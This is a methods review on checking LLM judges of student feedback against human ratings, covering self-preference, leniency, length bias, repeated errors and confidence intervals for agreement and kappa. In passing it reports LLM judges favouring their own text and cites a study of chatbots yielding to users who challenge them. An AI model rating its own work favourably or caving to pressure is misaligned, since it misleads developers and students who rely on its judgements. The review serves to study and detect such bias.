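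The choice of messages is another likely cause. The coders wrote explanations when they found a message hard to label, especially when labeling hallucinations, so the 45 messages probably contained far more hallucinations than usual. A model trained on them would learn to flag hallucinations too often. A developer who fine-tunes a judge on difficult cases should therefore include ordinary ones in realistic proportions.

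### Do people rate more holistically than judges?

In the 200 messages that people labelled, scores on several dimensions tended to rise and fall together. In 2,000 other messages labelled by the fine-tuned judge, most pairs of dimensions had almost no correlation. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score a person gives, and say the judge applies each part of the rubric separately. They consider this an advantage for safety checks, because a fluent, friendly tone doesn't stop the judge from marking down a false statement.

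The comparison doesn't establish this, because it used different messages for the people and the judge. The 2,000 messages came from a different set of ten models, and half of them concerned real assignments. The judge also gave almost all of them high marks for content, and the ten models' averages ranged from 91 to 99 out of 100. When nearly every message gets the top score, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Calculating both sets of correlations on the 100 test messages, which people and the judge both rated, could settle the question.

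If human raters have a halo effect, some of the disagreement on single criteria comes from their labels. A developer could reduce the effect by having raters score every message on one criterion before starting the next.

### Essay comments compared in pairs

Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, asked which of two comments on a school student's essay was better. GPT-5.1 had written all the comments, using three different prompts. The raters were three teachers with master's degrees in English education. After two practice rounds, their Fleiss' kappa on 30 pairs was above 0.85. They then labelled 150 pairs for each of three criteria:

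- specificity, which means referring to relevant parts of the essay
- helpfulness, which means giving advice the student can act on
- validity, which means describing the essay's quality accurately according to the scoring rubric.

The table shows how often each judge chose the same comment as the teachers. The last row is an estimate.

| | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
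| GPT-5.1, best prompt | 75% | 62% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 78% | 60% | 65% |
| Llama 3B, no fine-tuning | 40% | 26% | 51% |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned on general data | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned on feedback data | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| Always giving the commoner answer | about 75% | about 74% | about 72% |

For helpfulness, the estimate in the last row comes from the Llama model without fine-tuning. Its F1 was 0, so it never correctly gave the answer that counts as positive. Presumably it gave the other answer every time and was right for 26% of pairs. If so, always giving the positive answer would have been right for 74%, compared with 62% for GPT-5.1. The estimates for specificity and validity are rougher, and come from the fine-tuned model's accuracy, F1 and kappa. By these estimates, GPT-5.1 only equals the simple rule on specificity and falls below it on validity.

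If the order of the comments were random, each position would win about half the time. One position probably won so often here because it usually held the comment from the better prompt. GPT-5.1 could not have known this, so it is fairer to compare it with a coin toss, which it beat on all three criteria. Even so, someone who knew which prompt had produced each comment could have agreed with the teachers on helpfulness more often than GPT-5.1 did, without reading the comments. The fine-tuned models score each comment separately, so they can't have benefited from the order.

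A model with about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply, beat much larger ones. It needed far more training data than most developers of a feedback tool will have: about 41,000 examples for specificity, 14,000 for helpfulness and 99,000 for validity. Much of this data came from existing datasets or other language models. Some helpfulness examples pair feedback that university students used when revising an essay with feedback they ignored. Fine-tuning on general data, such as people's preferences between chatbot answers, gave much smaller gains, so the content of the training data mattered as well as the amount.

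For specificity, Chu and colleagues had an even more accurate method that needed no fine-tuning. GPT-4o listed the passages of the essay that each comment quoted, and a formula combined the share of the comment's sentences that referred to the essay with the share of the essay they covered. This method matched the teachers on 89% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.72. A developer with few labels may therefore get better results by turning a criterion into something a model can find and count than by asking the model for an overall verdict.

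The fine-tuned judges were also good at telling very good feedback from very poor feedback. Chu and colleagues had them pick the best and worst of eight comments on each aspect of an essay, and the teachers then rated the feedback for 300 essays from 1 to 5. For usefulness in revision, the feedback the judges ranked highest averaged 4.67, and the feedback they ranked lowest averaged 1.30. Very good and very poor comments are easier to tell apart than comments of similar quality, so this result doesn't show that the judges would rank similar comments correctly.

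### One overall choice between two messages

In *SEFL*, Zhang, Dilling and colleagues (2025) compared five small language models with versions they had fine-tuned to write feedback. Three people who work in higher education read 450 pairs of feedback messages, one from the original model and one from its fine-tuned version. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 judged the same pairs. Language models also wrote the assignments and the student answers, which included deliberate errors.

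The instructions named four criteria (accuracy, actionability, conciseness and tone), but everyone made one overall choice, with no ties allowed, so the result can't show which criterion caused a disagreement.

Kappa was 0.63 for one pair of human raters and 0.48 for each of the other two pairs. Zhang and colleagues report a range of 0.17 to 0.58 "across all model and human pairs", which may include pairs of LLM judges. Claude agreed with the human raters most, and GPT-4o agreed with them least. The choice of judge could therefore matter a great deal, even among leading models of the same period.

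The LLM judges and the human raters agreed overall that fine-tuning clearly improved feedback from the smallest models, but they diverged more on larger ones. The three raters preferred the fine-tuned version of the largest model in 94%, 77% and 81% of pairs. The judges' preference for fine-tuned versions shrank as the models grew, averaging only 58% for the second largest. A judge that detects large improvements in poor feedback may miss smaller ones in good feedback, which is a problem for a developer comparing two strong systems.

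### Recognising the same advice in different words

A related skill is recognising when two pieces of feedback ask a student to make the same change. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) tested this using feedback that experienced teachers and four language models wrote on 18 essays. Seven English teachers saw three pieces of feedback on the same essay and picked the one whose advice differed most from the other two. They made 458 judgements. The researchers then gave each pair a similarity score based on how often the teachers picked the third piece rather than either of the pair.

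GPT-4.1's agreement with the teachers depended considerably on how it was asked to compare the same feedback. Its similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with theirs when it did the same odd-one-out task as the teachers, 0.56 when it gave each pair a number from 0 to 1, and 0.47 when it said only whether the two were similar. Counting shared words gave a correlation of 0.37.

Nam and colleagues give 0.91 as the corresponding figure for people, but they obtained it by resampling the same teachers' judgements. It therefore measures how stable the human scores are, and probably overstates how well a new teacher would match them. Surprisingly, telling the judge about the essay topic lowered its agreement with teachers for three of the four models tested, including GPT-4.1, even though the teachers had found such background useful. Neither result measures whether the advice was good,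 since two pieces of feedback can recommend the same bad change.

### Yes/no labels and planted faults

*Large Language Models as Evaluators in Education* (2025) used criteria close to those of Scarlatos and colleagues. Three models wrote one-sentence hints for wrong answers to questions about children's stories. Five graduate students in AI rated the hints for 50 items from each of two story collections. Five LLM judges each rated every hint five times, and the researchers compared the judges' majority verdict with the students'.

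The majority verdicts agreed well on whether a hint was correct, whether it avoided revealing the answer and whether it gave guidance. They agreed less well on whether the hint diagnosed the child's misunderstanding and whether it was encouraging. The students also disagreed with each other on those two criteria and felt less confident about them. There was little to diagnose, because the researchers had chosen the wrong answers at random instead of taking them from real children.

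When the researchers left the criteria out of the prompt for writing hints, the total scores students gave the hints fell from about 4–5 out of 5 to 2.5–4, but the judges' scores hardly changed. Good agreement on the first set of hints therefore did not guarantee that the judges would notice worse feedback.

A developer can also test a judge by adding faults to good feedback and checking whether the judge detects them. *A Multi-Agent System for Feedback Quality Assurance* (Bulut and Walsh, 2026) reports such a test of a system of seven agents, which are language models with separate tasks. The system checks feedback on professional skills against six criteria, rewrites any message that falls short and checks it again. In 180 messages with added faults, its detection rate ranged from 80% for faults in actionability to 100% for failures to address the student as "you", with no false alarms.

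Testing a judge on planted faults takes little work because the developer already knows the right answers, but these faults may be more obvious than the ones a model makes by itself. On 841 ordinary messages, the system gave its own final versions an average score of 5.99 out of 6. It had rewritten this feedback to meet its own standard, so the score is not evidence that it agrees with people. Experts largely agreed with its decisions on messages it had flagged or revised, but any faults it missed would be among the messages it approved straight away.

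### The results side by side

| Study | What was rated | Human raters | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 200 messages on synthetic computer science work; 100 for testing | 3 researchers, mostly one per message | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | Kappa 0.32 to 0.46 by group; 0.69 pooled | Kappa 0.64 on 16 messages |
| Chu and colleagues | 150 pairs of essay comments per criterion | 3 teachers | GPT-5.1 | 62% to 75% of pairs | Kappa above 0.85 on 30 pairs |
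| Chu and colleagues | The same pairs | The same teachers | Fine-tuned Llama 3B | 82% to 86% of pairs; kappa 0.52 to 0.62 | As above |
| Zhang and colleagues | 450 pairs on synthetic assignments | 3 people in higher education | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | Kappa 0.17 to 0.58 | Kappa 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Nam and colleagues | Similarity of feedback on 18 essays; 458 judgements | 7 teachers | GPT-4.1 | Rank correlation 0.62 | 0.91 by resampling |
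| *Large Language Models as Evaluators in Education* | Hints for 50 items from each of two story collections | 5 graduate students | Majority of five models | High on three criteria, lower on two | Low on the same two |
| Bulut and Walsh | 180 messages with planted faults | None for this test | Seven-agent system | Detected 80% to 100% of faults by criterion | Not applicable |

The figures in this table are not a sound basis for ranking the judges. Qian and colleagues report the highest kappa, 0.69, but it pools 16 dimensions. Within each of the three groups, their judge's kappa is lower than the fine-tuned Llama model's lowest kappa on any criterion. Even that comparison is rough, because choosing between two comments is a different task from labelling one.

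Agreement between human raters also varies across studies. A kappa of 0.58 is about the level two human raters reached in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but well below the level teachers reached in the study by Chu and colleagues. The score a judge could get without reading the feedback varies too, from 67.5% for content in one study to about 74% for helpfulness in another.

The feedback also differs between studies. Language models wrote most of the messages, and in three of the studies the student work was artificial too. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, mostly used feedback from teaching assistants. To find out which of two judges is better, a developer therefore has to run both on the same messages and compare their judgments with the same human labels.

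The newest general-purpose judge in the table is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. Newer judges may make fewer errors, but a developer can't tell from these studies how many fewer.

### Which criteria do judges handle well?

The safest criteria are those an LLM judge can check directly in the text. Judges were good at identifying whether a hint revealed the answer, whether a message addressed the student directly and which parts of an essay a comment quoted. High agreement on such criteria still needs a check for skewed labels, since hints that reveal the answer, for example, may be rare.

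How well LLM judges agree with people on factual accuracy depends on the material. Judges agreed well with people about one-sentence hints on a children's story, but missed most of the hallucinations that human coders recorded in longer feedback on computer science assignments. A judge has to understand the assignment and the student's work, as well as the comment, to find those hallucinations. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with incomplete feedback in the study by Koutcheme and colleagues.

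Prompted judges did poorly on helpfulness in the essay study, and the seven-agent system missed more planted faults in actionability than in any other criterion. To rate either quality, a judge must predict what a student could do with the advice. Tone can be rated from the message alone, but it is difficult because people disagree about what counts as encouraging, so a more precise rubric may help more than a better model.

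Diagnosis is the hardest of these criteria to check from the feedback alone, because the judge has to work out what the student did, as with the comment about borrowing a ten.

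## What errors do human checks reveal?

Two judges can have the same kappa but make different errors. One may pass too many bad messages, while the other overrates messages that resemble its own writing. A prompt change that reduces the first error may not reduce the second, so a developer needs to know which error a judge makes. The ratings in a validation sample are often enough to identify it.

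### A judge that wrote some of the feedback

Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its own feedback. They used 90 student answers to 15 questions from an introductory Python course at a US university. For each question, students had to describe in plain English what a short piece of code does, without going line by line. Nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30 answers, so every answer received three human messages. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, wrote one message on each answer. The assistants and o1 worked from nearly the same guidelines.

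Three of the researchers scored all 360 messages without knowing who or what had written them. Then o1 scored the same messages with the same rubric. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa for each pair of these researchers, then for o1 paired with each of them.

| Criterion | Between people | Between people and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging what is right | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| Identifying issues | 0.44 to 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
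| Guidance | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.42 |
| Concealing the answer | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Conversational tone | 0.24 to 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Total score | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

The judge, o1, did worst at scoring how well messages identified issues. Two people gave the same score on 67% to 72% of messages, but o1 and a person did so on only 55% to 58%. Two-point differences were about equally rare in both comparisons, so almost all the extra disagreements were by one point. The rubric gives two points for stating the student's error clearly and one for implying it, and most scores in the study were 1 or 2. Much of the gap may therefore come from o1 distinguishing stated from implied errors differently than people do, rather than from overlooking the issue.

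People gave o1's messages an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the assistants' messages 7.9. As the judge, o1 rated its own messages higher than people did and the assistants' messages lower, and both differences were statistically significant. It overrated its own messages on acknowledgment, identification and concealment, and underrated the assistants' messages on acknowledgment and guidance.

### Testing for self-preference as a difference of differences

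A judge that rates its own messages above other messages may be scoring them accurately. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), compared the scores that a model gave to its own summaries and to those from other sources. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's a 2, Claude 2's summary received 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The result would be the same whether GPT-4 was biased toward its own summary or its summary was better.

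Human ratings of the same messages solve this problem. For the messages the judge wrote, the developer subtracts the average human rating from the judge's average rating. The developer then does the same for all the other messages and subtracts that second difference from the first. The human averages below are from Chen and colleagues' study, and the judge's are invented.

| | People | Judge | Judge minus people |
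|---|---|---|---|
| o1's messages | 8.5 | 9.1 | +0.6 |
| Assistants' messages | 7.9 | 7.5 | −0.4 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

People also preferred o1's messages, by 0.6 points, so only the remaining 1.0 point of the judge's preference counts as possible bias. A judge that was equally lenient towards all messages would score zero on this test.

To get a confidence interval, the developer calculates the difference separately for each of the 90 student answers. They subtract the human score from the judge's score for the o1 message, then subtract the average of the same figure for the three assistants' messages. If the 90 differences had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4. Comparing messages about the same answer also prevents a few unusual answers from distorting the result.

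Chen and colleagues tested the two sources separately. Both differences were significant and ran in opposite directions, so the difference between them must also be significant.

People rated one assistant's messages far above another's, at 9.6 against 7.0, but o1 rated the two roughly equally. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that o1 exaggerates all differences in quality. It also shows that o1 departs from human judgement even when it rates only feedback written by people.

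### Three explanations for the same result

The simplest explanation is that o1 prefers its own text, but it may prefer machine-written text in general. Chen and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that LLM judges give higher ratings to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the judge. Text from another model may be predictable too. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) showed people a story by one model and asked which of two other stories was more like it. When one was by a second model and the other by a person, people picked the model's story 91% of the time. The study used short stories, but feedback from different models may be similarly alike.

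The third explanation is training, since the human raters did practice rounds while o1 had only the written rubric. For example, the raters gave full marks for guidance to a message that told a student to explain the code at a higher level, then asked "What order are we printing them in?" Someone who had missed the practice rounds could reasonably call that vague. If the assistants wrote more of these brief, informal hints than o1 did, an untrained judge would underrate the assistants' messages even if it had no bias about who wrote them. One of the three raters had never worked with students on this course, yet agreed with the other two about as well as they agreed with each other, so practice may have mattered more than teaching experience.

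The study can't separate these explanations because it used one judge, which was also the only model that wrote feedback. A developer could have a model from another company write messages on the same answers, then use both models as judges. The bias is toward a judge's own text if each judge overrates only its own messages, and toward machine-written text if both judges overrate both models' messages. To test the effect of training, the developer could add practice messages and their agreed scores to the prompt and see whether the bias shrinks.

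The correct explanation matters most when a developer is comparing two models. A general preference for machine-written text would raise both models' scores and largely cancel out, but a judge's preference for its own text would not. In a comparison between a model and human teachers, any of the three explanations would mean that the scores are biased towards the model.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. A developer therefore needs to test each new judge for self-preference, however capable it is.

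### Leniency

The simplest check for leniency on a pass/fail criterion is to compare how many messages the judge wrongly passed with how many it wrongly failed. The subtraction judge wrongly passed 8 messages and wrongly failed 4. If its errors were equally likely to be in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time. So those 100 messages don't show that the judge's overall pass rate is too high, even though it missed 8 of the 20 bad ones. GPT-4's split on completeness, 34 to 3, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

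In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges of programming feedback were severely lenient. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models, almost 6,000 in total, and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also wrongly rejected the most valid ones.

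Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness". One likely cause is that a judge passes a message by default when it can't find anything wrong.

Judges may also accept work that is only partly right. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Accepting an unfinished task as a success was every judge's most common error and made up two-thirds of all errors. A judge of feedback would make the equivalent error if it passed a message as complete when the message named only one of two bugs. *OSReward* suggests explicitly telling the judge to verify completion, but leaves testing this to future work.

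A judge may also tend to answer "yes". Chen and colleagues describe a study by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues (2025), who asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to find three kinds of error in 52 student programs. The models often found nearly all the real errors, but at best 44% of the errors they reported were real. "Yes" meant a fault in that task but means a pass in most feedback rubrics, so the same tendency could make a model too strict in one task and too lenient in the other. A developer can check for it by asking opposite questions about the same 30 messages, such as "Is this feedback free of false statements?" and "Does this feedback contain a false statement?", and seeing whether the judge often answers "yes" to both.

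Some LLM judges are harsher than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which LLM essay graders gave lower scores than people and penalised minor errors that people discounted. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models scored each other's answers, and the models that received higher scores tended to give lower ones (correlation −0.69). Twelve models are too few to establish a rule, and a stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate. But a developer who replaces a judge with a stronger model can't assume that a correction for the old judge's leniency still applies.

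### Faults the judge cannot find

Koutcheme and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged some feedback because it couldn't find the errors in the student's program, and think it was probably less proficient in Dart than in Python. Detecting unwanted content, such as a model solution, doesn't require finding the student's error, and GPT-4 did it perfectly in their preliminary tests.

Detecting most of the invalid comments in the study by Jain and colleagues required this kind of understanding. Of the 453 that experts found, 362 made incorrect suggestions and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program. A judge can detect references to missing code by searching the program, but to detect an incorrect suggestion it has to compare the program with the task and the failed tests, and work out what the student was trying to do. A comment may also describe the error correctly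 but suggest a fix that doesn't work.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a student had described a short program line by line instead of saying that it prints two numbers in order. The feedback told the student they were "super close" and questioned their use of the word "input". It was friendly and specific, but the human raters gave it no points for identification or guidance. A judge that didn't recognise the line-by-line description as the main problem could easily have passed it.

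A judge's ability can also vary by subject. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models as judges of answers to general questions. On factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B's scores correlated with human scores at 0.59 and Qwen2.5-7B's at 0.68. On mathematics, Qwen's correlation was 0.51 but LLaMA's was 0.03, a difference that an average over all subjects would have hidden. LLaMA may not have been able to do the mathematics, although Tiwari did not test this directly.

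To test whether lack of knowledge is the cause, a developer can show the judge only the task and the student's work, ask it to list the errors, and have a teacher check the list. Suppose that, for the 20 bad subtraction messages, the judge misdiagnoses the pupil's error in 7 of the 8 cases where it passed the message, but in only 2 of the 12 where it caught the problem. Lack of knowledge would then be the likely cause, and a stronger model or a teacher's diagnosis in the prompt might help. A model solution alone may not be enough, since Koutcheme and colleagues gave GPT-4 one and it still passed half of the incomplete messages. If the judge diagnosed the errors correctly but passed the messages anyway, the developer should look at the prompt and rubric first.

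### Rewarding length

Many LLM judges have a verbosity bias, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear or accurate than shorter ones. The bias may arise because longer responses are usually better, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The paper also cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references can sway both LLM judges and people.

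Longer feedback is sometimes better, so a correlation between the judge's scores and length is not by itself evidence of bias. In Chen and colleagues' study, average human score and average message length correlated at 0.50 across the sources (nine assistants and o1), although with only ten sources this could be chance. The assistant who wrote the longest messages averaged 83 words and scored 7.8, while another averaged 22 words and scored 8.2.

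To test whether the judge favours length, the developer should subtract the human score from the judge's score for each message, then correlate the difference with the message's word count. A positive correlation means the judge values length more than people do. The developer should calculate this separately for each source of messages, because self-preference and a preference for length can look the same. For example, o1's messages averaged 61 words and the assistants' about 35, so a judge that rewarded length would have favoured o1's messages whoever had written them. However, the judge rated two of the assistants roughly equally even though one averaged 65 words per message and the other 22, which doesn't fit a simple preference for length.

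Tiwari instead tested whether the judges and human raters agree only because both prefer longer answers. After controlling for length, LLaMA's correlation with human scores went from 0.28 to 0.27, and Qwen's from 0.34 to 0.36, so length explained almost none of the agreement. Human scores rose slightly with length, while Qwen's fell slightly, the opposite of a verbosity bias. But half of the answers were 77 characters or shorter, so these results may not apply to feedback of several sentences.

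A developer can also test for a length effect without new human ratings by adding a sentence with no useful content to 20 or 30 messages and having the judge rate both versions. If the longer versions score higher on identification or guidance, the extra words are raising the judge's scores.

### Repeating the same wrong rating

Developers sometimes run a judge several times and treat matching scores as a sign that it is reliable. Tiwari's main experiment tested whether this is justified. A very small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the two judges each scored it three times with the same rubric.

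| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average size of the difference from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Mean signed difference | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent but less accurate judge. Its three scores for an answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.3 points, yet were typically about 28 points from the human score. Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain this gap, since pairs of raters correlated at 0.97 on average. That correlation is far higher than in the feedback studies, perhaps partly because bad answers from such a weak model were easy to recognise.

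An LLM judge given the same prompt does nearly the same calculation each time, so it tends to repeat its mistakes. Reducing the randomness in its output can make it more consistent, but not more accurate.

Running the judge twice on the validation sample shows how much of its error is random. Suppose the subtraction judge changes its verdict between runs on 3 of the 100 messages and disagrees with the teachers on 12. A majority vote over repeated runs could correct at most about 3 of those 12 errors, however many times the developer ran the judge.

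A second judge is a better test, but two judges can share the same mistakes. In Tiwari's experiment, LLaMA and Qwen correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either did with human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid comments. Even when several judges agree, a developer needs human ratings to know whether they are right.

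### Reading the disagreements one by one

A validation sample of 100 messages might contain 10 to 30 disagreements on a criterion, few enough to read in full. Reviewers should first check whether the software recorded the judge's answers correctly. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of judgements had no usable label, often because the judge's output didn't match the expected format or the comment it was supposed to rate. Repairing most of these judgements, without changing the judges, cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8.

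For the remaining disagreements, a reviewer who has not already rated the messages should read the student's work, then the feedback, and choose a rating before seeing the other two ratings. The reviewer should also write down a reason. For the subtraction judge, the 12 disagreements might turn out like this.

| What the reviewer found | Messages | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed a fault in the feedback | 5 | Test whether it can diagnose the pupil's error |
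| The judge failed a sound message | 2 | Look for a criterion that the judge reads too strictly |
| The rubric supports both ratings | 2 | Rewrite the criterion |
| The teacher was wrong | 3 | Correct the label, after checking some agreements too |

Teachers' ratings can be wrong. A teacher may skim the student's work late in a long session or enter the wrong rating. Qian and colleagues also suspect that a good overall impression may raise teachers' scores on single criteria. In the subtraction example, a teacher who looks only at the answer, 35, might accept the comment that the pupil forgot to reduce the tens. A judge that reads the working correctly would fail the comment and appear to be mistaken because it disagreed with the teacher.

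Disagreements between an LLM judge and human raters are more informative when the raters agreed with each other. When Thennal D K and Hatzel compared GPT-5's judgements of story similarity with those of two annotators, agreement was 81% overall but only 68% on the two types of comparison that most divided the annotators. Some of those disagreements were probably over comparisons with no clear right answer.

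Correcting only the teacher's three mistakes would raise agreement from 88% to 91%. This makes the judge look better than it is, because rechecking only the disagreements can't lower the figure or reveal mistakes that the teacher and the judge share.

Suppose the reviewer also checks a random 22 of the 88 agreements and finds one message that both the teacher and the judge got wrong. That is one mistake in a quarter of the agreements, so the estimate for all 88 is four. Correcting the teacher's labels on those four would turn them into disagreements and lower the agreement rate from 91% to 87%, slightly below the original 88%. An estimate based on one mistake is very rough, so the developer should also report the original figure, along with how many labels the reviewer checked and changed among the agreements and among the disagreements.

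## How much can 30, 100 or 300 rated messages show?

One mistake among 22 rechecked agreements gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, because another 22 could easily have contained none or two. Every figure from a validation sample is uncertain in this way, since the developer wants to know about all the messages and the sample includes only those that people happened to rate.

Suppose a judge agrees with teachers on exactly 90% of a course's 10,000 messages. The developer doesn't know this, and asks a teacher to rate 30 messages drawn at random. The judge should match the teacher on about 27. By luck alone, though, about one such sample in 14 would show agreement on 24 or fewer (80%), and nearly one in five would show agreement on 29 or 30. This variation between samples is sampling error. Its typical size is the standard error:

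standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the true agreement rate and *n* is the number of rated messages. At 90% agreement, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points for 30 messages, 3.0 for 100 and 1.7 for 300. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many messages. The size of the course hardly matters, so 100 messages say about as much about 10,000 as about 100,000.

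### An interval for the agreement rate

A developer sees only one sample and has to work backwards from it. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, which is where about 95% of samples fall. If *p* is now the observed rate and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*).

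For 27 agreements in 30 messages, this gives 85.5% plus or minus 11.1 points, or 74% to 97%. The interval extends further below 90% than above it because the true rate can't exceed 100%. The table compares this interval with two alternatives, all calculated at 90% observed agreement.

| Rated messages | Agreements | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 74% to 97% | 73% to 98% | 79% to 101% |
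| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% | 84% to 96% |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% | 86% to 93% | 87% to 93% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is, but is usually a little wider than necessary.

The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Most textbooks give this formula, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for evaluations of language models. Miller's examples mostly have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it for smaller sets. In their simulations of tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The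 Wilson interval came close to its stated level even in smaller samples.

That figure averages over true rates from 0 to 100%, but the approximation is worse near the ends of that range, where a good judge's agreement rate lies. If the true agreement rate is 90% and people rate 30 messages, the binomial distribution implies that the normal interval contains the true rate in only 81% of samples, while the Wilson interval contains it in 97%.

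Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing messages from the rated sample, were also too narrow in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found the same for most types of bootstrap with fewer than 100 items, and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate or agreement rate.

### When the sample contains no errors

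The normal approximation fails when the judge makes no errors in the sample, because its interval shrinks to a single point. A judge that errs on 5% of messages would still make no errors in a sample of 30 about one time in five.

To find an upper limit, the developer asks how high the error rate could be before a sample with no errors became unlikely. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in 30 messages is (1 − *e*)³⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives *e* = 9.5%. For other sample sizes, the same calculation gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. No errors in 100 messages is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and no errors in 300 with up to about 1%. These limits are one-sided. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 30 messages is slightly higher, at 11.6%.

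The rule also applies to a single kind of error, with *n* as the number of messages on which the judge could have made that error. In the study by Koutcheme and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly failed none of the 123 messages that the expert passed on perceptivity. Its published recall of 1.00 is compatible with wrongly failing up to about 2.4% of such messages. The judge can wrongly pass only messages that the expert failed, so *n* for wrong passes can be very small when bad feedback is rare.

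### An interval for kappa

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, has a larger standard error than raw agreement:

standard error of kappa ≈ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-4 and the expert agreed on completeness for 75.3% of the 150 messages. Chance agreement was 52.4%, so kappa is 0.48. The standard error of the agreement rate is 3.5 percentage points, and dividing it by 0.476 (1 − 0.524) gives a standard error of 0.074 for kappa. The 95% interval for kappa therefore runs from 0.34 to 0.63. The table shows the intervals the same percentages would give at other sample sizes, with Landis and Koch's labels.

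| Rated messages | 95% interval for a kappa of 0.48 | Labels within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.16 to 0.81 | slight to almost perfect |
| 100 | 0.30 to 0.66 | fair to substantial |
| 150 | 0.34 to 0.63 | fair to substantial |
| 300 | 0.38 to 0.58 | fair to moderate |

With 30 messages, the interval overlaps all five labels from "slight" upwards, so calling the agreement "moderate" conveys almost nothing. The label also depends on the scale: 0.48 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but "weak" on McHugh's stricter one. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents the two scales side by side.

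The formula is an approximation that treats chance agreement as known, although the developer estimates it from the same messages. Statistical software generally uses a longer formula, which gives 0.35 to 0.61 for completeness. The two formulas differ more when most messages pass. For perceptivity, where kappa was 0.22, the short formula gives −0.07 to 0.51 and the longer one gives 0.04 to 0.41. Neither range is very trustworthy, because the judge gave only four messages a failing rating.

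With a small sample, it is especially easy to conclude that a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give in when users challenge them, had two people label the same 30 items. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper concludes from this similarity that ambiguous items probably caused most of the judge's errors. But if the labels split about evenly, a kappa of 0.40 from 30 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.73. These figures could easily occur even if the two people generally agree with each other far better than the judge agrees with them.

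### Splitting the results

An overall result from 300 messages can be reasonably precise while the results for parts of the sample are not. If the messages are split equally among three groups of students, each group has 100. If the judge agrees with the human ratings 90% of the time in two of these groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 8 percentage points, so agreement that was really 5 points lower for one group could easily go unnoticed.

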